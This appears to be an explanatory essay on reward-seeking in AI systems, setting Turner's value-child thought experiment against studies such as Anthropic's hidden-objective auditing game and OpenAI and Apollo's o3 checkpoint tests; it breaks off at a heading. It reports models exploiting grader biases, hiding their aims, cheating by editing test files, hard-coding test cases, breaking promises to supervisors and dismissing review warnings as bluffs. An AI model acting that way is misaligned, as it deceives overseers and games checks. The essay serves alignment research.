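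Only the boy who wants estimated approval is satisfied when the scribbles on the blackboard make his model return 10 million. The boy who wants the ideal verdict asks why a fully informed and impartial mother would be so pleased with some scribbles. He can think of no reason, so he concludes that his model is broken. He also stays away from the gym, because an ideal mother's feelings about the teacher would not affect her verdict. A boy who wanted his *actual* mother's approval would also ignore scribbles that worked only on his model, but he would still go to the gym.

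Turner does not think that a cleverer judge removes the problem. In a related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner says that an agent that cares only how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce does not care about diamonds. That may well be true. But while this agent has a reason to find plans that would deceive the smart person, who can still make mistakes, it has no reason to deceive itself about what she thinks. If premise 1 is true, and goodness and the ideal evaluator's approval always agree, no plan deceives the ideal evaluator, so the agent has no deceptive plan to find.

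### The best-looking of a thousand plans

Wanting the ideal verdict doesn't make the boy good at predicting it. Suppose he considers 1,000 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. His score for each plan is its true value plus an error, which is independent of the true value and follows the same distribution.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages about 3.24, so the best-looking plan has an expected score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, and the plan is worth about 2.3. If the boy could see true values, he would choose a plan worth about 3.2.

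This is the optimizer's curse. Whoever picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick an overestimate, whatever is being estimated. A boy who estimates goodness directly, with errors of the same size, also picks a plan that scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. So Value-child has no advantage here if he simply takes the best-looking of a thousand plans.

In this example, though, the curse only leads to disappointment. If the boy considers a million plans instead of a thousand, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4, so the error is larger but the plan is still better. Turner's disasters require a different kind of error, one that is rare and enormous. Suppose that one plan in a million is a blackboard trick, which scores 10 million and is worth 0 on average. A list of 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of including one, so the boy will probably never notice that such plans exist. A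 list of ten million almost certainly includes one, and he will choose it, even though it is worth less on average than the plan he would have chosen from the shorter list.

Turner accepts that nobody escapes the curse altogether. Someone choosing between three research projects may be grumpy while thinking about the second and wrongly drop it, but that mistake is survivable.

### Looking for errors and avoiding them

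The boys' aims start to matter when they can choose which plans to consider. Suppose there are a thousand familiar plans that are easy to judge, a thousand ordinary ones, and a thousand strange ones that are hard to judge. The plans' true values have the same distribution in each group, and only the size of the errors in judging them differs.

| Plans considered | Standard deviation of the error | Expected score of the best-looking plan | Its expected true value |
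|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Strange | 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

Evaluation-child chooses the strange plans because he can expect a 10 for them. Value-child makes the same calculation but chooses the familiar plans, accepting a lower score to get nearly three times as much of what he cares about. The boy who wants an ideal mother's verdict also chooses the familiar plans, since an overestimate of her approval is worth nothing to him.

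The same caution helps when a list mixes ordinary and strange plans. In this example, a plan's estimated true value is its score divided by one plus the square of the error's standard deviation. An ordinary plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, while a strange plan that scores 6 is worth only 0.6. Evaluation-child chooses the strange plan, and the other two boys choose the ordinary one.

This assumes that the boys know which plans are hard to judge. If value-child mistakes a strange plan for a familiar one, he will trust its score too much, and a wide search is likely to turn up some plans like that. Turner answers that an agent with its own values also thinks about what to think about next. If it expects a line of thought to fool it, it has a reason to leave that line alone. One commentator applied this to planning methods. An agent that considers rating every possible plan and choosing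 the top-rated one will see that that plan would probably be a trick, and will plan some other way.

Turner's critics were less sure that reflection is enough. People reflect on their thinking and still join cults and invent disastrous ideologies, sometimes while honestly trying to answer a hard question. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would have many more chances to go wrong. Another commentator imagined value-child reading popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that value-child might do this, but said he would not have been looking for a way to fool himself. The operation would be a mistake by value-child's own standards, while what evaluation-child does at the blackboard is not a mistake by his.

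This seems right, and it describes the difference better than the contrast between values and evaluations does. By the same test, the boy who wants an ideal mother's approval *would* be making a mistake at the blackboard. Someone in the discussion proposed a similar agent, which is loyal to an ideal standard and treats its own ratings as rough guesses about that standard. Such an agent can judge that searching for its own highest rating would serve the standard badly. Turner doubts that people work this way, and thinks their values are collections of learned habits with no ideal standard behind them. Even if that is true of people, it may still be possible to build an agent that does work this way.

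### Almost-value-child

Turner's comparison begins after the mother has given value-child the right values, and critics asked how she did it. While raising him, she has to tell good behaviour from bad, and she can make mistakes. She might, for example, praise him whenever he takes on something difficult, and so teach him to value difficulty. This boy, whom one critic called almost-value-child, enrols in increasingly hard courses and his grades keep falling.

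Developers can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose they reward an AI for making diamonds, and it holds a picture of diamonds up to the camera. They mistake the picture for real diamonds and reward the AI, which learns to value pictures of diamonds. It will then pursue pictures as skilfully as evaluation-child pursues marks. Badly instilled values and a flawed evaluator can thus fail in much the same way, with a capable agent acting on somebody's misjudgement.

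One of Turner's several replies is that evaluation-child's mother has two jobs. She must make him care about her evaluations, and she must make those evaluations hold up against every plan he will ever think of. Value-child's mother only has to make him care about the right thing. Her praise has to be accurate about what he actually does while he is growing up, not about everything he could imagine doing. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against a system as capable as itself, and about 90% confident of this even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the system.

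Turner also thinks that values can be slightly off without disaster. If two people obsessed with diamonds became superintelligent, both would still make diamonds, even if one preferred pink stones and the other white. Errors in evaluation are not safe in this way, because if even one plan is wildly overrated, evaluation-child will choose it.

The main critic answered that both jobs depend on the same skill, judging plans correctly. A mother who judges well enough to instil the right values may also judge well enough to be a safe evaluator. The critic admitted that the standards might differ, with instilling the values requiring a solution to only 80% of the problem and the evaluator requiring more than 99%. If so, Turner has most of what the argument needs.

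How much harm imperfect alignment does depends on which mistakes the developers make. A preference for pink stones is harmless, but an AI that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might fill the world with quartz. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues complain that researchers have paid too little attention to when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify handing decisions to an AI. Turner's dispute with the critics illustrates this, since each side can give an example in which its own kind of imperfection does little harm.

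The critics also thought Turner had pictured a rather poor evaluator, one who sees a finished plan and gives it a number. A better one could read the reasoning behind a plan, and could refuse any plan that made the AI more intelligent without doing the same for the evaluator. It also needn't decide in advance what matters. If it is unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are more valuable, it can give the highest mark to a plan for finding out, whereas an AI that simply values diamonds has no reason to look into sapphires. This is the attraction of indirect normativity, and it led the main critic to lean, if forced to choose, towards evaluation-seeking systems for tasks where people don't yet know what they want.

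### A mother whom nothing can fool

Suppose the mother is perfect and gives every plan the mark it deserves. Turner grants that such evaluators exist as mathematical functions, and that the plan they rated highest would be one we actually wanted, but objects that nobody will find one. That is a serious objection to building an AI this way, but it doesn't count against premise 1, which concerns only what is true of an ideal evaluator.

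Firth's list of ideal traits may be incomplete. His observer imagines every possible act as vividly as if perceiving it, including the act of reciting a speech that would wreck the judgement of anyone who heard it. The observer knows that the speech would do this, since that is a non-ethical fact. But this knowledge doesn't by itself protect the observer, just as knowing that a drink will make you drunk doesn't keep you sober. One critic, imagining himself as the judge in Turner's case of the 5,000 years, said that he would spend the first 4,999 making himself and his AI assistants wiser. If he still doubted that he could safely look at the plan, he would return an error message instead of a mark. Turner answered that some plan would get past him unless the whole procedure was flawless. A defender of the ideal evaluator can stipulate that it is flawless, but must then add immunity to persuasion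 to Firth's list.

With that addition, Turner's argument no longer applies to the boy who wants the ideal verdict. His target and value-child's target rank every plan in the same order, so neither child has a reason to look for plans that would fool the mother. They would act differently only if one estimated better than the other. The only remaining objection to the boy is Turner's claim that he doesn't care about hard work. That claim is about motive, like the difference between Alicia and Brandi, and doesn't imply any difference in how he spends his school day.

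Evaluation-child, however, gains nothing from having a perfect mother, because he consults only his model of her, which still returns 10 million for the scribbles. He becomes safe only if the model is also perfect, in which case Â, A* and G all agree and there is no error left to exploit. So developers who tell a system to seek an ideal evaluator's approval also need to know whether it treats its own prediction as evidence about the verdict or as the thing it wants. They could test this by showing the system that its model overrates scribbles and offering to correct it. A child who wants the ideal verdict would have good reason to accept, because he would otherwise waste his afternoons scribbling on the blackboard. Evaluation-child would have reason to refuse, because the correction would lower the score he wants to maximise.

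## A model trained to please a biased reward model

Evaluation-child is imaginary, but researchers at Anthropic have built a language model that resembles him. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things no user wants. They then asked other researchers to work out what was wrong with it.

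### Fifty-two invented biases

The team invented 52 biases for reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for omelettes, and to poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. They supposedly give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The team then generated many documents, such as blog posts and academic papers, that treated the biases as fact and credited their discovery to a fictional University of Oxford study. Training Haiku on these documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning, led it to believe that reward models really have the 52 biases.

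That belief did not by itself make Haiku act on the biases. In a second stage, the team trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five. These included the extra verse and the reward model's supposed preference for answers that mention calling 911 whenever the law comes up. At first Haiku readily said it was aiming for high scores, so the team also trained it never to give its reasons.

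Haiku also began to exploit the held-out biases. When asked for a one-line poem, it added a rhyme about the poem roughly 85% of the time. When it completed an answer about top law schools 50 times, it recommended calling 911 in 42% of the completions and urged the user to vote in 56%. Urging users to vote was one of the 47 trained biases, but nobody had rewarded Haiku for mentioning 911. It also became more likely to exploit new biases described in a prompt.

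A model that had learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to show the five held-out biases, since practice at putting chocolate in omelettes doesn't teach a model to write poems about poetry. Anthropic points out that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that they all supposedly score well. The best explanation is that Haiku had learned to do what it believed reward models score highly. It knew about the five held-out biases only from the documents, so in those cases it was acting on estimated approval (Â) and not on any score it had received.

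### Why the biases had to be bad ones

Suppose the team had given its imaginary reward models 52 sensible preferences, such as correct sums, working code and warnings about dangerous drugs. Training on 47 of them might well have improved the model's behaviour on the other five. This improvement would not show that the model was modelling an evaluator, because a model that had come to care about its users would improve in the same way.

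The biases help separate these explanations because they make what a grader approves of differ from what is good. A model that tracks what is good leaves chocolate out of an omelette, whatever it believes about reward models. If the man on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, it sends him to a pharmacist or a doctor, while a model that wants to please the reward models in the documents has a reason not to. The biases are also arbitrary, so a model can't infer the held-out ones from the others by asking what would be helpful.

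### Four teams look for the objective

Anthropic gave the model to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about how it had acquired its behaviour. Three teams also had a sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers showed the teams one of the odd behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

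The data mattered so much because it contained the documents about reward models, though they made up a very small part of it. A team that found those documents could read the list of biases or ask the model for all the information it had about them. Interviews also gave useful hints. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter. When auditors started its answer with text that looked like private notes, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

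One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable idea. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then browsed the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model biases.

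In a follow-up comparison of eight auditing techniques, this time without blinding, Anthropic found that searching the training data for text similar to the same sentence worked as well as the autoencoder. The autoencoder may therefore not have extracted a secret, although it first seemed to have done so. It did better than the search when starting from an omelette recipe that included chocolate. The search found only more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases. Turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

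Researchers who later traced the model's calculations found some evidence of habits as well as a general strategy. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But when the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, ordinary cooking features unrelated to reward models contributed most to the choice. Training had directly rewarded chocolate but never the extra verse, so it makes sense that Haiku learned a chocolate habit in addition to its general strategy.

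The follow-up also tried getting the model to speak as someone other than the assistant, since the team had trained only the assistant to keep the secret. The model revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it completed a third-person description of the assistant. The first rate is below the 2.4% for texts the model wrote with no prompt. Its training data included so much about reward-model biases that it sometimes mentioned them unprompted.

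Later audits of the same model used AI systems as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling many investigators' findings raised this to 42%. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave their investigators a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. With this tool, the investigators could find the objective without any training data, although the descriptions sometimes include invented details.

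A sparse autoencoder did not help in that experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained it only on generic text, and it picked out features for individual behaviours, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward-model bias. An auditor who relied on it could easily have concluded that Haiku just had a collection of odd habits.

### Reward models, or anyone at all

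The held-out biases are strong evidence against the explanation that Haiku learned 47 separate habits, but they also fit other explanations. All 52 biases came from the same documents, so Haiku may have learned to do whatever the Oxford study described. Or it may have become more willing to follow anyone's preferences. The table shows how training should change a model's behaviour under each explanation.

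| What the model learned to do | Held-out biases | New preference of a reward model | New preference of someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 separate habits | No change | No change | No change |
| Whatever the invented study described | Increase | No change | No change |
| Whatever anyone prefers | Increase | Increase | Similar increase |
| Whatever reward models prefer | Increase | Increase | Little or no change |

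The last two explanations differ only in the final column. One test gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a preference, such as for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. Some versions attributed the preference to a reward model and others to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports that the gap between these two kinds of version grew by 11 percentage points over Haiku's training. The effect is modest, but it is the most direct evidence that Haiku's strategy was about reward models in particular.

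Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They used the same documents, trained on 46 biases and held out five. Their Llama also came to exploit the held-out biases, but only when they trained it on pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring. When they trained it only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more than before and the held-out ones less.

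The researchers suspect that a flaw in their filtering caused this. They meant to remove every example where a held-out bias could have applied, but they may have missed some in which the answer didn't use the bias. Imitating those answers would teach the model to leave the bias out. Even so, the result suggests that the documents alone do not guarantee that a model will learn a general strategy, and that it can learn the trained behaviours without one.

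On the test with news articles, Llama's preference for pleasing reward models over others grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* tested the same Llama model for this preference more directly. Each prompt attributed a preference to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers, and asked for something simple, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. Across 2,250 answers, the model complied 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for readers.

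These differences have a margin of error of about four points, so a gap of 11 points should have shown up if the test measured compliance well. There are reasons to doubt that it did. Hoffend included no condition without a stated preference, so we don't know how often the model would have used bullet points anyway. The scoring was also crude, as Hoffend acknowledges. An answer counted as mentioning a historical figure from before 1900 if it contained the digits "18" anywhere, so a recipe for bread baked at 180 degrees would count.

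Hoffend's code also gave the model its prompts as plain text, without the formatting that marks a chat. In the original Haiku, a feature for reward-model biases was active in all of a set of 100 short chats, but in only one of them when researchers removed the chat formatting. If Llama works similarly, its strategy may have been mostly inactive during the experiment.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama a second "honest persona" that reviews the model's answers. The persona flagged 96.6% of the biased answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones, although its training had included none of the 52 biases. An ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the documents flagged 46.1% of the biased answers. The persona often gave the reason too, writing in one review that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically".

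*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a related method with a different result. The adapted model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours but never stated that it was trying to get a high score from a reward model. The adapter was trained on models with one planted behaviour each, which may be why it missed a cause shared by many behaviours. Llama evidently links some of its behaviours to reward models, but it could be recalling that link from the documents, so the reviews don't prove that the link causes its behaviour.

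The follow-ups weaken the original reading more for Llama than for Haiku. Both models exploit biases that nobody trained them to exploit, but only Haiku shows a clear preference for pleasing reward models over pleasing people. Llama may be closer to a model that does what anyone prefers, which would still be evaluator-modelling, but not of reward models in particular.

Hoffend's experiment cannot settle whether Llama was modelling an evaluator or tracking value, because most of the preferences in it were harmless. A model that was simply helpful would also use bullet points after learning that readers like them. Hoffend suggests a stronger test would use evaluators with conflicting preferences, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does with graders and other authorities.

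### A planted objective and a known bias

Anthropic put the objective into Haiku on purpose, so the experiment shows that a language model can have a general strategy of pleasing graders, but not that ordinary training produces one. The planting may also have made the strategy easier to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 models with planted behaviours and found that those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic leaves much stronger internal traces than realistic training probably would.

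Real reward models have biases. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all five reward models tested tended to favour responses that agreed with a user's wrong answer, even on questions where they could otherwise pick out the right one. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open reward model often preferred responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

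A chat model trained on such a grader may well learn to agree with its users, but we couldn't tell from this whether it was modelling the grader. Training rewarded agreement directly, so the model could just as easily have learned it as a habit. To repeat Anthropic's test, developers would need a bias that the model knows about but that training has never rewarded. Anthropic had such biases because it invented the full set and chose five that training would not reward.

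The test would not work with an ideal evaluator, which has no biases to hold out. The audit would also have been harder, because the organisers gave each team an odd behaviour to explain. If Haiku had learned to please an ideal evaluator, its omelettes would have been ordinary, and the auditors would have had no odd behaviour to investigate.

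## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints: changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Anthropic set out to make Haiku please reward models. OpenAI had no such aim when it trained o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, so o3 can show whether ordinary training produces evaluator-modelling. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They tested four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to make it more capable. None had received safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

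Like the predictor and the value-tracker, a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers' intention act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. They would act differently only if they believed that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. The researchers use this to measure what they call reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. High scores alone do not show reward-seeking. For example, a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly, hitting targets for points, scored well without representing a grader.

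### Two copies of the same model

Python programmers commonly build a list with either a for-loop, which adds the items one at a time over several lines, or a list comprehension, which does the same job in one line. Both are correct, so a model that switches from one to the other is probably responding to somebody's preference.

The researchers make two copies of a checkpoint. Using synthetic document finetuning, as Anthropic did with Haiku, they train copy A on documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, while users prefer loops. Copy B's documents reverse the two preferences. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party, and then both copies get the same programming tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog,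 define the result as a difference between two rates:

grader gap = (how often copy A uses comprehensions) − (how often copy B uses them)

If copy A uses them in 90% of its answers and copy B in 30%, the gap is 60 points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero. The researchers compare odds when averaging over many tasks, because a rate that starts near 100% has little room to rise. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does going from 90% to about 93%.

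The documents have to mention a second party because models infer what one party wants from what another wants. In an early trial, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions. A model that cares about users could similarly assume that users like whatever graders reward. Documents in which users prefer loops are meant to block that assumption. The researchers also ran the test with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation in place of users.

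The documents never describe AI models adopting either style. If they did, the model might simply copy what it had read about other models.

### Why the researchers did not use a prompt

It would be much easier to tell the model in a prompt that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, but the model may not believe it. Such claims are false and often implausible, since few executives care about quotation marks. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

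The researchers also tried prompts and found signs of this. One late checkpoint read that the grader preferred double quotes, wondered whether the test was about loyalty to OpenAI's leadership, and chose single quotes. With GPT-5.5, a later model with safety training, placing the conflict in the user's message gave grader gaps of 19 and 40 points. When the researchers added a one-line tag that tends to make models think about being tested, the gaps fell to −9 and −5.

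Prompts also did not show that later o3 checkpoints were more reward-seeking than earlier ones. The researchers count this against prompts, because they expected an increase and the document method found one. That reasoning is partly circular, since the study was partly meant to find out whether reward-seeking increased. GPT-5.5's reversal is a better reason to distrust prompts, because a measure of a stable tendency should not change sign when someone adds a tag.

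### Models with known targets

To check the document method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they had the model act to please the chosen party in situations where the parties disagreed, kept the runs in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal. They then trained the version on these rewritten runs.

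On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training had moved it towards users on every set of tasks. If they are right, the method is more reliable for showing that a model has changed than for ranking the parties it serves.

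In a similar check, prompts also correctly identified the party that a model had explicit orders to please, so the check alone does not show that documents are the better method. A harder test used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where only passing the tests mattered. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had taken to cheating less thoroughly.

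A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to respond to a grader's preference for comprehensions. The larger gaps therefore suggest that learning to cheat also made the models more sensitive to graders' preferences, much as Haiku's training on 47 biases carried over to five others.

### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers next used documents about honesty. Half the models learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other half learned the reverse. In the test, a model can finish a coding task only with a certain editing tool, but a supervisor will let it proceed only if it promises never to use that tool.

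The table compares the results with what four simple kinds of model would do.

| Model | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
| Follows the leadership | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Cares about honesty itself | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
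| Cares only about finishing | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Early o3 checkpoint | Breaks it in 40% of runs | Breaks it in 24% of runs |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Breaks it in 87% of runs | Breaks it in 9% of runs |

The late checkpoint behaves much like a model that follows the grader. Its odds of breaking the promise are nearly 70 times as high when it believes the grader rewards completion, while the early checkpoint's odds only about double. A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators, shows the same pattern.

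The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted completion changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it honest in most runs, even though its documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only those honest runs could easily have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

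This test is also better evidence about value-tracking than the tests of coding style. A model that wrote loops to please OpenAI's leadership would still be modelling an evaluator, though a different one, while a model that cared about honesty itself should keep a promise regardless of which party wants it kept. Telling these apart requires a grader who can favour the wrong action, which an ideal evaluator never does.

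### Whether the grader's pull grew during training

To follow the change through training, the researchers finetuned 36 copies of each of the four checkpoints and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. They scored only coding style, although ten of the sets involved dilemmas such as whether to disable a safety monitor. The average gap between the grader and each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) grew in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The researchers put the probability of growth at almost 100% in all three cases. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the gap between users and European law probably grew too.

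Results varied around this average. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in the test with the promise, but on a set of ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

Later checkpoints might have been better at using what they had learned from the documents. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly and the other party's at high rates. While working on tasks, though, later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still grew. But this left very little to analyse, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten sets with dilemmas.

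A more serious problem is that, in their reasoning on four of the sets, the models mentioned almost only the grader's preference. A model that remembers that graders like comprehensions, but forgets that users like loops, may write comprehensions believing that users will like them. The second party was included to rule this out, but that works only if the model recalls what that party wants. Restricting the analysis to correct answers doesn't help much, because an answer counted as correct even if it recalled only the grader's preference.

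The researchers could reply that what a model recalls is evidence of what it cares about. In their trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, each version recalled its own target's preferences best. The promise experiment is also less open to this objection, since breaking a promise wouldn't normally please anyone who hadn't asked for it. In one published run, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against broken commitments, then broke its promise because it expected the grader to check whether the tests passed. But the researchers picked that run as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often the model weighed both sides.

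They have not yet tested another possibility, that "grader" is a more natural idea than "user" to a model that has become a better programmer. They suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code.

### What else the documents might change

Training on documents produces a new model, but the researchers want to draw conclusions about the original one. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, gives an example of how this can go wrong. They trained Kimi K2.5 on documents saying that developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes underperformed, but its reasoning showed that it believed the developers had already erased those abilities and that it was no longer clever enough to do well.

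The follow-up also points out that document training could undo some of a model's safety training, so bad behaviour afterwards would reveal little about the original model. This matters less for the o3 checkpoints, which had no safety training, than it would for a released model.

More capable models may recognise the documents as fake, just as models sometimes recognise a test in a prompt. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one, in which a model trained to cheat wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. The search covered only written reasoning, so it would have missed any doubt that showed up only in a model's activations. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents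 didn't change its beliefs.

### When the grader is wrong or absent

Suppose OpenAI had released the late checkpoint unchanged, and a clinic asked it to write a program that calculates doses, then checked the program on three sample patients. A model that pursues what looks correct to the grader can write code that recognises those three patients and returns the expected answers. One of the models trained to cheat did something similar when it wrote a special case into its solution to satisfy an impossible test.

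If the clinic checks nothing, there is no approval to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes the approval as undefined in this case and concludes that the model's behaviour is no longer tied to its developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues add that a perfect grader would not remove this danger, because the model could still behave badly wherever nobody was grading or the grades had no effect.

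How a model behaves when nobody is scoring it depends on its goal. If the goal is a high score, it has nothing to gain, but if the goal is to do what a grader *would* approve, it can carry on as before. Turner's system, which picks plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them, is an example of the second kind. A model that aims at an ideal evaluator's approval can also carry on, although no one is there to correct its predictions.

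The experiments do not show which of these the o3 checkpoints would do, because the researchers changed what the models believed a grader wanted but did not train any of them to believe that no grader existed. A model can also misjudge a grader who is present. OpenAI has described how a model might recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. A model trying to pass would then fail because it had wrongly predicted what the grader would approve.

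Developers who catch a reward-seeker misbehaving might try to train the behaviour away. The follow-up suggests that the model could learn only that graders check for certain things in certain settings. It would then behave well in those settings and keep misbehaving elsewhere.

### Approval as an end or as a means

Brandi wanted a saint's approval so that she would be popular. A model could likewise want a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from changing its goals. The researchers call this instrumental reward-seeking. They call it terminal reward-seeking if the model wants the approval for its own sake. While a grader is watching, both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards, so both have the same grader gap.

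When a grade has no consequences, a terminal reward-seeker still wants a good one, whereas an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to try for one and may pursue its other goal instead. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes testing for this difference by changing what a model believes about the grader's power over the model's long-term goals. For example, developers could teach one copy that low grades lead to retraining and another that nobody ever uses the grades. If only the first copy tried to please the grader, its reward-seeking would be instrumental. Nobody on the team has reported running this test, but the follow-up guesses that today's reward-seeking is mostly terminal.

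Others who have studied the same o3 run are less sure. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple task in which a hint offers a reward for disobeying an instruction about which number to give. The late checkpoint took the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It sometimes did so even after reading that a human would review its reasoning, having concluded that the warning was a bluff.

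A commenter on that work argued that a model with a secret long-term plan would be unlikely to cheat so openly, because developers who caught it might retrain it. One of the researchers replied that the checkpoint had no safety training and had never had much reason to look well behaved. The model might also have judged, they said, perhaps correctly, that nobody would pay for an expensive retraining over a toy problem. The researcher doubted that this model was capable of a coherent long-term plan, but thought that nobody could determine its ultimate goals from its behaviour.

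The released o3 took the hint less often. In the same exchange, the commenter thought that safety training had probably reduced the cheating for mostly the right reasons. The researcher answered that the released model still cheats in ordinary use, and behaves better partly because it recognises some situations as tests of its alignment. If so, safety training made o3 better at judging when honesty would count, and perhaps also more honest.

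There may also be more than two motives to tell apart. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current task, and warns that several similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. One model might want a good grade on the current task, while another wants developers to keep using it. Both would write comprehensions on a coding task with a visible grader.

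## Claude Fable 5: reasoning about graders found inside a model

In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Mythos 5 comes across a prescription for warfarin at ten times the normal dose. A machine will dispense it at three o'clock, and no pharmacist is on duty. The model's written reasoning describes this as "a classic agentic safety test" and considers what the correct behaviour for the test is. The model then decides to raise the alarm without touching the prescription. A system that cared about the patient might do the same, so we can infer little about motive from the decision. We can learn more from the reasoning only because the model wrote it down.

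Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a search for reasoning that the model does not write down. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was thinking about its grader while it trained on coding tasks, so they examined its activations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). They studied a different version from the released one, and Anthropic warns that results for the released version could differ significantly.

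### Knowing about a grader and playing to it

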